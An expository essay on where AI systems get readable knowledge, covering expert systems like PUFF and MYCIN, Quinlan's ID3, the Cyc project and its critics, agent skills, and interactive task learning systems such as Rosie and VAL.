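# Human curation and interactive teaching as sources of readable knowledge for AI systems

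## Knowledge people can read and knowledge held in learned weights

An artificial intelligence system can get its knowledge from people who write it down, from people who teach it interactively, or from training on data. Writing and teaching usually produce sentences, rules, logical statements or task plans that a person can read and edit. Training a neural network produces learned weights, millions or billions of numbers that hold what the network has learned but that nobody can read directly.

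Researchers have long disagreed about how much of an AI system's knowledge should come from people. This matters in practice because an operator who can read what a system relies on has a chance to catch a mistake before the system acts on it. That chance depends on some distinctions that are easiest to see in a very small example.

### One fact in several forms

An English sentence such as "A cup must be upright to hold water" is the easiest form of readable knowledge to write and check. It is also imprecise, so readers use common sense to decide whether it covers a sealed travel cup or a cup of ice.

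A logical statement fills nothing in:

∀x ∀t [ Cup(x) ∧ HoldsWater(x, t) → Upright(x, t) ]

In words, any cup that holds water at a given time is upright at that time. A program can derive consequences from this rule mechanically. For example, if a cup is on its side at noon, it holds no water at noon. But a sealed travel cup can hold water while lying in a bag, which makes the rule false, so somebody has to notice the exception and add a condition for it.

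An if-then rule ties knowledge to a particular situation and action, such as "IF the task is to pour water into a cup AND the cup is not upright, THEN turn the cup upright first." This rule helps with pouring but not with carrying a full cup across a room, which needs its own rule.

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between named things, such as *cup → holds water only when → upright*. A link joins two things, but this fact involves three (the cup, the water and the position), so an engineer has to put the condition in the label, as here, or create an extra node for "holding water" and link all three to it. Someone must first settle the ontology, the set of categories and relations used to express the facts. For example, they must decide whether a cup is a kind of container and whether position is something an object can have. A knowledge base is an organised store of such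 facts and rules that a program can search or reason over. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl, in *Towards Explainable Automated Knowledge Engineering with Human-in-the-loop*, describe graphs with millions of entities and billions of statements.

A neural network can hold the same knowledge without containing an entry for it. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Engineers train a language model by having it predict each next word in a huge quantity of text. Whenever a prediction is off, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly towards values that would have predicted better. After training on enough passages about overturned mugs and spilled tea, the model gives a high probability to "spilled" after "he tipped the cup over and the water".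 That prediction depends on many weights, which also contribute to many other predictions.

Experiments on real models support this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to that fact. They also found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, that adds "John" to the output both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. Altering that neuron to correct a mistake about the software could therefore also affect the model's answers about the Gospel.

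Learned weights cannot be read directly, but the tools for interpreting them have improved. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of individual neurons in one model. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. How far this approach can go is disputed. After testing 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026) reported in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the number of neurons a model needs for each word or word-fragment rises with model size, about twentyfold from the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family. Interpreting a larger model therefore means reading more neurons for each word or word-fragment.

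All these forms can contribute to a world-model, a system's internal account of how the world works, which it uses to predict and plan. The cup fact is a small part of such a model. A world-model can consist of written statements, weights, or both.

### Curation, teaching and vetting

Curation is the work people do to write, select, organise and maintain knowledge. Its classic setting is the expert system, a program that reasons from a specialist's knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, an expert system that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests at a San Francisco hospital. All of PUFF's diagnostic knowledge was in 55 rules, which were not in any textbook and which engineers drew out of a single lung physiologist with the help of 100 selected cases. Under one rule, roughly paraphrased, there is strongly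 suggestive evidence of emphysema (0.9 on a scale to 1) if the patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways, at least a mild defect in gas diffusion, a total lung capacity of at least 110% of the predicted value, and a share of air left in the lungs after breathing out that exceeds prediction by at least 10 points.

In interactive teaching, a system gains knowledge by asking, acting or explaining, and a person answers or corrects it. TEIRESIAS, another program Feigenbaum describes, did this for MYCIN, an expert system for blood infections and meningitis. When a doctor disagreed with a diagnosis, TEIRESIAS led the doctor back through the chain of rules behind it until the doctor identified the faulty step. The doctor then used TEIRESIAS to repair the rule or add a new one, and the program reran the case to see whether the doctor now agreed.

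In vetting, a machine proposes knowledge and a person checks it, before or after the system uses it. This practice also dates back to the 1970s, when META-DENDRAL, a Stanford program, inferred rules for how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer. Chemists judged the rules excellent and published them. Vetting has since become common in building knowledge graphs. Zhang and colleagues write that people still oversee this work, but increasingly by "enhancing or validating algorithmic suggestions".

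### Reading, predicting and editing

The word "transparent" can refer to three separate properties of an AI system, and writers often don't specify which they mean. A person may be able to read an item of knowledge (understand what it means), predict from the items what the system will do, or change the system's behavior as intended by editing an item.

PUFF shows that an expert can read every rule in a system and still not foresee what the rules will conclude together. Feigenbaum reports that as the engineers added rules and ran more cases, the physiologist who had supplied the rules was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by gaps, inconsistencies, and wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules already in place. This is one anecdote about one expert, told by a researcher who was promoting the method. But the rules should have been easy for the physiologist to follow,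 since there were only a few dozen and they covered his own subject in his own vocabulary.

A robot might have one rule to turn a cup upright before pouring and another to turn an upright cup over to drain if it is wet from washing. Both rules are sensible, so a person who checks them one at a time will approve them. But a robot that follows both may turn a freshly washed cup up and down indefinitely when told to pour water into it.

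People can also predict a system's output without reading its rules. The engineers tested PUFF on 150 new cases, and its diagnoses agreed with the expert's in roughly 90 to 100% of them, depending on the disease and how strictly agreement was defined. A doctor who knew only that record and had never seen PUFF's rules could have predicted its next diagnosis fairly well.

Rules did best on ease of editing. Feigenbaum credits their size, saying that people can add, remove or change rules with great flexibility if each rule is small enough to understand and large enough to mean something to the specialist. Even an easy edit may have unintended effects, since one rule can take part in many chains of reasoning, so it makes sense to rerun the case after an edit, as TEIRESIAS did. Engineers can change a network's behaviour by training it further without understanding which weights matter, but they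 can misjudge the result. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and concluded that most of those they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Readable rules are convenient to edit, but the field moved away from them, largely because they took so much labour to acquire. Feigenbaum was already calling the acquisition of specialist knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in 1977, and the name stuck. Quinlan (1986) wrote in *Induction of Decision Trees* that interviews between a specialist and an engineer typically yielded a few rules per day, while a complex task might need hundreds or even thousands. At three rules a day, a thousand rules take 333 working days. PUFF needed less than 50 hours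 of its expert's time, but it did a single narrow job, and its engineers took the reasoning program ready-made from MYCIN.

More interviewers would not have solved this problem, because experts cannot simply recite what they know, much of which is good guesses and good practice. Feigenbaum wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and found that this knowledge emerged only through painstaking work on many specific problems. Adding knowledge quickly also caused trouble. Around 1967, so much was accumulating in DENDRAL, the chemistry program that preceded META-DENDRAL, that its builders feared it would become too rigid, and this fear pushed them towards rules.

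Learning from examples looked like the way out, since a specialist who cannot state a rule can usually still label a case. Quinlan's program ID3 worked this way. His illustration has 14 Saturday mornings, each described by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, and each labelled as suitable (9 of them) or unsuitable (5) for some activity. ID3 has to find questions that sort the suitable mornings from the others. It measures the uncertainty in a group of p suitable and n unsuitable mornings as

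I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n))

which is 0 when all the mornings are alike and 1 when they split evenly. For 9 and 5 it comes to 0.940. The program then works out how far each attribute would lower that figure, taking the average over the resulting groups. Outlook lowers it by 0.246, humidity by 0.151, wind by 0.048 and temperature by 0.029, so ID3 asks about outlook first and repeats the calculation inside each group. The finished decision tree fits in a sentence: overcast mornings are suitable, sunny ones are suitable if humidity is normal, and rainy ones are suitable if there is no wind.

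Anyone can read that rule, even though no person wrote it. Learned knowledge can therefore be readable, depending on the form the learning produces. Quinlan distinguished programs that learn by adjusting internal parameters from programs that acquire structured knowledge, and ID3 was one of the latter. It handled training sets of up to 30,000 objects. Michalski and Chilausky, two other researchers of the period, claimed that rules made by machine could outperform rules made from interviews in practical trials. Bloomfield thought this claim important enough to need scrutiny.

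The bottleneck had partly moved, though, because somebody still had to choose the attributes. If two mornings match on every attribute but have different labels, no tree can separate them. Often an expert also had to pick the examples and make sure they included the rare cases. Neural networks trained on raw text or images largely remove the need to choose attributes, but they don't produce a readable tree. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* that an expert system could justify a conclusion by listing the rules it had used, whereas they found deep learning models "largely uninterpretable".

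### Four views, and systems that mix them

Four positions have come out of this history. The first is that people should write the knowledge by hand, as the builders of Cyc set out to do with a very large store of common sense. The second is that people should teach the system, correcting it as it asks questions and acts. The third is that machines should propose the knowledge and people should check it. The fourth is that machines should learn whatever they can from data and people should interpret the weights afterwards.

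Few current systems are pure examples of any of them. The clearest mixture is an AI agent working from an agent skill. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in steps using software tools. The skill format's site, Agent Skills, defines a skill as a folder containing at least a text file with a name, a description and instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. At startup the agent receives only the names and descriptions of its skills. When a task matches a description, the agent loads the full instructions into the text the model is working from and follows them, running scripts or opening other files if needed. A household robot might have a skill for serving drinks that includes the line "keep the cup upright".

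Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, developed the format and published it as an open standard in December 2025. It has since given the standard to a foundation under the Linux Foundation (Willison, 2026), and Microsoft's *Agent Skills* documentation describes skills in much the same terms. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as having four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a test for when to stop, and an interface through which other programs can call it. The policy may be written instructions, code or a learned controller, so a skill in this broader sense need not be readable. People with experience in the field select or write curated skills, while agents produce other skills themselves, and this difference affects how well agents perform.

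A written skill is as readable as PUFF's rules and easier to edit, but it is harder to predict what an agent will do with it. PUFF applied its rules with a fairly simple reasoning program, so a patient person could in principle have traced any diagnosis by hand. A skill takes effect only through a language model's weights, which also contain other knowledge and affect how the model interprets the instructions. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new hire, and advises skill writers to watch how the agent uses the skill in real work and look out for "unexpected trajectories".

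## The case for knowledge written by people

Cyc is the longest-running attempt to write a machine's knowledge by hand. By Cycorp's account, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat founded the project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, and it became a separate company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. Lenat wanted Cyc to contain what specialists and everyone else take for granted, rather than more specialist rules like PUFF's. For instance, it would include the facts that nobody can be in two places at once and that a person has to be awake to eat.

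### Expert systems without common sense

Lenat loved to tell the story of a 1980s computer program that diagnosed his Chevy with measles, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023). Presumably the program had no rule excluding cars as patients. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that all expert systems were brittle in this way, doing well on the problems their builders had foreseen and failing on the rest.

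Lenat and colleagues' main example is a rule that looks harmless: if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has x. People find this sensible because they know what doctors, patients and interviews are. The program has only the labels. They show this by rewriting the rule with meaningless labels: if F083 of A, B and C gives D, conclude F002 of B and C. The program would run exactly as before. When it makes a wrong diagnosis because a patient lied about illegal drugs or insanity in the family, somebody has to add an exception, list the things people lie about, and update the list as social attitudes change.

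Cyc was supposed to work out such exceptions itself. The person entering the rule would first connect its terms to things already in the knowledge base, recording that a medical interview is a kind of querying and that querying is a kind of communication. Cyc's general entry for communication required that the listener understand the message and that the speaker want to convey it, and its entry for remembering required that the memory be accurate. By negating these constraints, Cyc could list ways for the medical rule to fail. The patient may have misunderstood the question, not wanted to answer truthfully, or misremembered, and the doctor may have misunderstood the reply. Nobody had to write those exceptions specifically for medicine, and the same general entries would also work for a rule about job interviews.

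Lenat and colleagues thought a large knowledge base would also ease the acquisition bottleneck, because people learn new things mostly by noting how they differ from familiar ones. Someone describing Britannia metal can copy the entry for pewter and change a few details. A system with a couple of hundred entries seldom has one close enough to copy, but a very large system usually does.

The project had a testable plan. The team would first encode about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with the common sense needed to understand them. Understanding a three-sentence article on coke, the fuel, required knowing that half a lump of coke is still coke, and that nobody runs an industrial process unless its products are worth more than its inputs. Between 1988 and 1993, a larger group of lightly trained people would encode the other 30,000 or so articles by copying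 and editing earlier entries. In 1985, each article needed dozens of new common-sense entries, but Lenat and colleagues guessed that this would fall to one for every ten articles after a few thousand articles had been encoded.

### How Cyc stores knowledge

Cyc's first entries were frames, records with named slots to fill in. Frames coped badly with many ordinary statements. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things, and "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize" puts one attitude inside another. These examples come from Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, a progress report written when the system had about a million hand-made assertions. By then the team had moved to a logical language called CycL. A simple assertion in it looks like this:

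(relationAllExistsCount Dog anatomicalPart Leg 4)

It means that every dog has four legs among its body parts. "Dog" and "Leg" here are terms in Cyc's ontology that only look like English words. An English word with several senses gets a separate term for each, so a pen for writing and a pen for animals are unrelated in CycL. A program with both terms and the usual size of each object can work out which pen is meant in "The box is in the pen" and which in "The pen is in the box".

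Logic also separates meanings that English grammar runs together. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same form, but the Swedes share the king:

∃k ∀s [ Swede(s) → KingOf(k, s) ]

∀s ∃m [ Swede(s) → MotherOf(m, s) ]

The first line means that one k is king of every Swede s. The second means that each Swede has a mother m, who may differ from one Swede to the next.

Almost everything in Cyc is true only by default, and much of it only in certain circumstances. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, except during heart surgery. Cyc therefore files each assertion under one or more contexts, which its builders call microtheories. Assertions must be consistent within a microtheory but may conflict across microtheories. Cyc can name some Jedi in its Star Wars context, for instance, and answer that there are none in its real-world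 context. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), a technical overview for customers, describes giving two specialists who disagree their own microtheories, so that a user gets both recommendations and the reasoning behind each.

Early versions of Cyc attached a number to each assertion to show how certain it was, as PUFF did with its 0.9 for emphysema. Lenat dropped the numbers because nobody really knew what they should be, and having dozens of people invent them for hundreds of thousands of rules had become unmanageable. Cyc now gathers arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them, generally preferring the more specific. For example, if Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, the fact that most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home is an argument that he does too. But if most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, Cyc prefers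 the argument that Fred does, because it is more specific.

### One inference, step by step

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through a small case. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc needs six common-sense rules to get from the situation to an answer:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, so the girl is this person's child.
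2. People love their children, so this person loves her.
3. Anyone who sees an event knows who did what, so this person knows that she walked.
4. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, so this person is happy.
6. When something makes people happy they smile, so this person is smiling.

Cyc proves that the person is smiling by assuming the opposite and combining that assumption with the rules until it reaches a contradiction. If a user asks why, Cyc can answer with those steps, and each rule has a record of where it came from.

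The logic is sound, but the rules are only usually true. If each of the six rules held independently in 95% of cases, all six would hold in about 74%. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and a hundred independent rules that each held in 99% of cases would all hold in about 37%. The conclusion may still be true when a rule fails, and a counter-argument may reveal the failure. Even so, as Lenat and Marcus acknowledge, a long chain of readable, individually reasonable steps is weaker evidence than it looks.

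Speed was the harder problem. A general theorem prover, a program that can in principle derive whatever follows from a set of statements, is far too slow on a language as rich as CycL. So the team wrote specialised reasoners, each quick at one kind of question. One stores chains of location in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without working through every link. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. Lenat admits in a footnote that the general prover had timed out on more than a million consecutive queries, and that the team quietly switched it off around 2013, with no effect except that Cyc ran slightly faster.

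### What Lenat and Marcus ask of a trustworthy system

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone. In his obituary for Lenat, *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, he describes helping to finish the 2023 paper when both men knew it would probably be Lenat's last. It came out on 31 July, a month before Lenat died.

The paper lists sixteen abilities that a general AI should have before anyone trusts it where mistakes would be serious. The first is explaining its answers, so that a user who keeps asking "why?" eventually reaches basic facts whose source is on record. People usually demand less of each other. Four others are kinds of reasoning: deduction, induction, analogy, and inference to the best explanation, as when a janitor presumes that tonight's chairs are the same ones as last night's. The system has to handle statements with "every" and "some",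 and nested attitudes, such as one person's belief about what another wants. It should revise its beliefs when new information arrives, weigh arguments for and against, and keep track of the context in which a statement holds. It needs a model of the person it is talking to and another of its own knowledge, so that it doesn't state a guess as confidently as a well-supported claim. Its ethical principles must be explicit and open to inspection by everyone they affect. It must also be fast enough, have enough language and physical ability for the job, and know a great deal about the world.

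Lenat, who founded Cyc, helped write this list, and it suits Cyc rather well. But he and Marcus concede that language models were broader and faster, and much better at conversation. They suggest five ways to combine the two kinds of system.

- Cyc and the language model could check each other, each trying to defend the negation of what the other had just produced.
- Cyc could generate millions or billions of obvious truths for models to train on. People seldom write down that they believe cats can breathe, so text from the internet rarely includes it. Cyc might also filter falsehoods out of the training text.
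- The model could translate English into CycL, and Cyc could repair the result and add it to the knowledge base. When the Cyc team tried this with GPT-3, on a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the translation looked impressive until they noticed that the date was doing the touching.
- Cyc could derive new consequences from a conversation and pass them to the model to put into English.
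- Cyc could supply the reasons for a conclusion that a statistical method had reached without any.

Lenat and Marcus give an example of the last from a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistics on patients' genomes had turned up many links between mutations and diseases, most of them noise. For each link, Cyc searched for a causal chain that could explain it. One chain ran from a mutation to a neighbouring gene, then to that gene's protein and a reaction that, some ten steps later, interfered with bone turnover. This explained a patient's early osteoporosis. The chain also implied that the patient's vitamin D would be slightly raised, which researchers could check in the records. This seems the most convincing part of the paper, because checking a new prediction can show that the causal chain is wrong, so the explanation does more than reassure the user.

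The paper's examples of foolish errors, such as ChatGPT saying there was no way to know whether Romeo dies in the play, come from 2023 models and are a poor guide to current ones. The argument about explanations holds up better because it doesn't depend on how often a model is wrong. Cyc's reasons are the steps it used, but a language model asked for its reasons may produce a justification that it made up or that belongs to a different solution, as Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*.

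### What Cyc achieved

By 2021 Cycorp counted about 1.5 million concepts and more than 25 million rules and assertions in Cyc. Its overview lists an oil company that used Cyc to monitor production and explain each alarm, a bank that used it to check compliance with regulations, and the US Department of Defense, which used it to devise tests for weapons systems too complex to try out in reality. At the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc helped researchers phrase database queries. One query was for patients "who had appendectomies in 2016 and 2017". Cyc had a rule that a part removed from an object generally can't be removed again, so "and" had to mean "or".

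MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes another use of Cyc, by Lucid, a company set up to commercialise it. While looking for insider trading, the system picked out two people and inferred that they knew each other because an organisational chart showed they had sat next to each other years before.

These applications offer some support for Lenat's claim that knowledge makes further knowledge easier to add. Cycorp says over 99% of the knowledge a typical new application needs is already in the knowledge base. A rule that narrowing a pipe raises the pressure upstream has been used for oil pipelines, arteries, traffic and drinking straws. Interviews with a customer's specialists often took as little as four or five hours, compared with nearly 50 for PUFF. But these figures come from the vendor, and percentages of such a large base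 can mislead. Cycorp says a network security application enlarged the knowledge base by only one ten-thousandth. On a base of 25 million assertions, that is 2,500 new ones, about 45 times the number of rules in PUFF.

### Why few researchers adopted it

Tudor and colleagues write that Cyc's reception outside Cycorp was "lukewarm", and suggest that one reason may be that it was closed. Cycorp kept the full knowledge base proprietary, which made it hard for other researchers to judge how much it covered. A public offshoot, OpenCyc, had little success and was eventually shut down. Marcus told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that Cyc had a reputation for being unwieldy and that hardly anything had been said about it publicly for a decade. Stephen Wolfram, who has spent decades building his own computational knowledge system, admired Cyc, but writes in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His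 Quest to Capture the World* (2023), "I never managed to actually use CYC myself".

Critics also doubt Cyc's inference. Wolfram considered Cyc a "magnificent experiment" which showed, if nothing else, that logic alone is not enough to represent the world. Tudor and colleagues object to the computing power that so many reasoners need, and to the extra layer of reasoning that decides which of them to call. Another difficulty is that building the reasoners often relied on the same kind of interviews engineers had long held with specialists, this time to extract ways of thinking. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team showed its chain of steps to people who could do the task quickly, asked them how they avoided all that work, and often wrote another reasoner from the answers. A fact can also be in the knowledge base, in readable form, and still fail to affect an answer because no fast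 reasoner uses it in time.

The most damaging criticism is that Cyc never stopped depending on hand-coding, which was meant to be temporary, and its builders' own reports support this. In 1995 Lenat described the first million assertions as priming a pump, after which Cyc would learn by reading and by machine learning, beginning in the mid-1990s. In 2016 he spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc and said that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge. Yet in 2023 Lenat and Marcus reported that people still checked each axiom by hand before it went in, although software had sped up the work, and that Cyc's understanding of English was often not good enough. They also found that larger teams generally got less done in total, whereas the 1985 plan had relied on a large group of lightly trained staff.

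Some defenders reply that rivals gained speed by giving up too much. Lenat and Marcus call the simplified logics of most other systems "baby-talk", unable to express ordinary sentences from the news. Another reply is that the piece Cyc lacked was language understanding, which language models can now provide. This is plausible, but accepting it means conceding that the breakthrough came from learned weights. Tudor and colleagues blame Cyc's complexity rather than hand-written logic itself. They propose s(CASP), an open-source reasoner with a small number of mechanisms, and explain how it could provide each of the sixteen abilities. Related programs can learn its rules from examples. Given one bird that flies and a penguin that doesn't, such a program produces two rules: birds fly unless they are abnormal, and penguins are abnormal. Their evidence consists of small examples like this and existing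 applications, which show that a simpler design is possible but not that it would do well at Cyc's scale.

Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues write in *A Community-Driven Vision for a New Knowledge Resource for AI*, a paper with more than thirty signatories, that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource like Cyc "still persists in AI". Others who shared Lenat's concerns have given up hand-coding. Sowa (2026) says in *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc* that he and Lenat agreed on the fundamental issues, but that his own group has worked since 2000 on deriving knowledge from existing sources.

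### Cycorp since Lenat's death

Cycorp has outlived its founder and still describes itself as based in Austin. The Org's *Stephen Garrison* lists Garrison, a former management consultant and White House aide, as president and co-chief executive. The business now focuses heavily on hospitals. Cycorp's *The Next Generation of Enterprise AI* advertises products that record billable care, handle refused insurance claims, forecast what care patients will need after discharge, and plan staffing, and it says that more than 200 hospitals trust them. Another product directs the flow of patients through a hospital, and Cycorp's *Hospital Advisor* compares it to an air traffic controller. Cycorp says it also offers Cyc for supply chains and as a general "Knowledge Layer" for large firms.

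That is a respectable outcome for a company whose core technology dates from the 1980s. But it is weak evidence that the hospitals are paying for common sense, since conventional software also handles billing and staffing.

### Experts who write for language models

Most people who write knowledge for AI systems today write agent skills in ordinary prose. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of doctors who turn diagnostic experience into treatment procedures, engineers who write down how they troubleshoot, and policy specialists who write review criteria and safety limits.

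Lenat believed that specialist rules were brittle without common sense, so he had people write the common sense down. A language model already has much of it in its weights, so people can write just the specialist rules instead. For example, a current model given the rule about the doctor's question can suggest, without being told, that patients sometimes lie. But people can't read the weights directly, and Lenat wanted common sense written where anyone could check it.

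One reason to have experts write the instructions is their judgment. A model's training data may include the official procedure from textbooks and manuals, but it is less likely to include what an experienced nurse or engineer does when the procedure doesn't fit, because much of that is never written down. Zhou and colleagues say that people build up this know-how, including ways to handle exceptions, through repeated practice and can then put it into a skill.

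Experts can also be precise where precision matters. If a drug must never be given to patients with a certain condition, a specialist can write that rule with the right threshold and exceptions, and a colleague can check it. Zhou and colleagues consider this control over conventions and safety-critical rules the main strength of human authorship.

Knowledge written by people also makes accountability possible. Every assertion in Cyc can be traced to a source, a context and a date. A hospital can keep the same record for its skills, so that when an instruction turns out to be wrong, the hospital knows who wrote it, who approved it and which version was in use. Nobody can do that for a belief a model learned from its training text. However, the hospital's record shows only what the agent was told, while Cyc's trace also showed how the system got from there to its answer.

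Zhou and colleagues also note that hand-written skills are slow to produce and maintain, and that in practice they often serve as a starting set for automated methods. The argument from judgment is also limited by an old problem, which is that much of what experts know still comes to mind only when they face a case.

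## The case for teaching a system through interaction

Advocates of interactive teaching want to collect experts' knowledge as cases bring it to mind. They argue that few people can write a statement in CycL but almost everyone has explained a job to a new colleague, so many more people could teach a machine than program one. A system that asks when it is stuck also gets the knowledge it lacks, whereas someone writing a knowledge base has to guess what the system will need.

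### Learning a task by asking about it

*Interactive Task Learning* (Laird, Gluck and colleagues, 2017) sets out a research programme for machines that people can teach. As *VAL* (Lawley and MacLellan, 2024) summarises the programme's aims, a machine should learn whole tasks from people through natural interaction, which may include gestures and diagrams as well as language. What it learns should be general enough to use in new situations, and its teachers, including those with no technical training, should be able to read and change that knowledge.

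John Laird's group at the University of Michigan had already built an example. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2012) describes a robot arm that handles foam blocks on a table under a camera. Four places on the table stand for a stove, a dishwasher, a garbage bin and a pantry. The agent can pick things up, put them down and point at them, but it starts with no words for colours, shapes or positions, and no verbs except those for its built-in actions.

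Suppose the teacher types "Store the orange triangle." The agent doesn't know "orange", so it asks whether the word describes a colour, a size or a shape. It doesn't know "store" either, so it asks what the goal is, and the teacher answers that the triangle should end up in the pantry. If "in" is also new, the agent asks about that first. Each question opens a smaller conversation inside the earlier one, which resumes when the agent has its answer. The teacher then spells out the actions one at a time while the arm performs them.

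Once the triangle is in the pantry, the agent reviews its record of the episode. It simulates each action using a built-in model of the action's effects, works out which conditions the result depended on, and turns them into if-then rules. The triangle's colour didn't affect the result, so the agent leaves it out of the rules and can now apply "store" to other objects.

The agent needed one example per colour and about 13 per shape. After about three examples of each of six prepositions, it judged 94% of 144 arrangements correctly. New verbs took an average of 1.26 examples per command. The agent needed so few examples partly because its designers had already supplied a lot, including separate measurements of colour, size and shape and a model of every basic action. A teacher could add "orange" in a minute but could not have taught the agent "shiny", because it had no measurement for that.

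Rosie, a later system from the same line of work, learned games and robot tasks from typed instructions. Its builders, James Kirk and John Laird, acknowledged that it understood only a "restricted subset" of English. Lawley and MacLellan reproduce part of a lesson in which a person teaches Rosie tic-tac-toe. Rosie asks for the name of a legal action, and the person answers "Place". Rosie then asks, "What are the verb and parameter arguments associated with this action?" The person answers "move 1 to 2".

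Most people who know tic-tac-toe would not know how to answer that question. To teach Rosie, a person had to learn how it represented actions internally, which is the kind of formal knowledge that teaching was supposed to make unnecessary. The cause was the parser, the part of the program that turns sentences into logical structures. Conventional parsers require particular words in particular arrangements, so a synonym, a typing error or an unclear pronoun can make them fail unless an engineer has planned for it.

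### How VAL turns a conversation into a task

VAL, short for Verbal Apprentice Learner, replaces the parser with a language model but keeps a conventional program in charge. It learns to play Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a cooking video game. Lawley and MacLellan show what happens when a user types "Cook an onion":

1. The language model splits the instruction into single steps, puts them in order of time and replaces pronouns with the things they refer to. "Cook an onion" is already a single step.
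2. The language model looks for a known action with the same meaning. VAL starts with only two actions, moveTo(object) and pressSpace(), and neither means cooking.
3. Since nothing matches, the program asks "How do I cook an onion?" The user replies that VAL should get an onion, put it in the pot and turn it on.
4. The program runs the same procedure on this reply. The language model splits it into three steps, and has to work out that "it" is first the onion and then the pot.
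5. "Get an onion" matches nothing either, so VAL asks how to do that. The user tells it to go to the onion and hit space.
6. Both of these steps match built-in actions. The language model picks the missing argument from a list of objects in the game, which gives moveTo(onion) and then pressSpace().
7. The language model names the new action "get" and decides which arguments can vary. The program stores get(x) as moveTo(x) followed by pressSpace().
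8. VAL goes on to the steps with the pot, asks about any it can't match, and finally stores "cook".

A user who explains the remaining steps in the same way ends up with a tree roughly like this:

- cook(x)
  - get(x)
    - moveTo(x)
    - pressSpace()
  - putInPot(x)
    - moveTo(pot)
    - pressSpace()
  - turnOnPot()
    - pressSpace()

Researchers call this structure a hierarchical task network. Each task breaks down into smaller tasks until only actions the game can carry out directly remain. Because x can stand for any ingredient, the user can ask for a cooked tomato without giving another lesson.

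The language model sometimes matched "get an onion" to moveTo, perhaps because getting an onion starts with going to it. To catch such mistakes, VAL has the model turn the chosen action back into a sentence, such as "go to the onion", and check whether that sentence means the same as the user's words. If it doesn't, VAL treats the step as new and prompts the user about it. This check accepted 79% of the matches that users judged good and rejected 99% of those they judged bad.

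The language model therefore translates, while the conventional program controls when questions are asked, tracks unfinished ones and stores the results. The program also carries out stored tasks by following the tree down to the built-in actions, without consulting the language model. A user can tell from the tree exactly which actions cook(onion) will trigger. But the language model still matches each new command to a task, so the user can't tell from the tree whether "make lunch" will start cook(onion).

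Lawley and MacLellan also tried giving cooking tasks directly to the language model. It generated plausible steps that the game doesn't have, such as washing the knife. Current models make fewer such mistakes, but a model may contain a great deal of information about cooking and still lack details of how a particular kitchen works. The people who work there can teach it those details.

### Who can teach?

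Lawley and MacLellan recruited 12 people from university communities and asked each to teach VAL to make onion soup. Participants first practised making the soup themselves and read a tutorial on teaching VAL an unrelated task. The researchers recorded five milestones: picking up an onion, putting it in the pot, turning the pot on, plating the soup and delivering it. Participants had a list of the actions VAL knew and an undo button. VAL also asked them to approve or correct most of the language model's decisions, so that an early mistake wouldn't disrupt the later steps.

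Nine of the 12 participants reached every milestone. Two got VAL to cook the soup but not to plate or deliver it, and one reached no milestones. Crashes stopped two of these three. The study had three crashes in total, two of which happened because the language model returned text in the wrong format. Ten participants used the undo button, a median of six times. Many found the constant requests for approval tedious.

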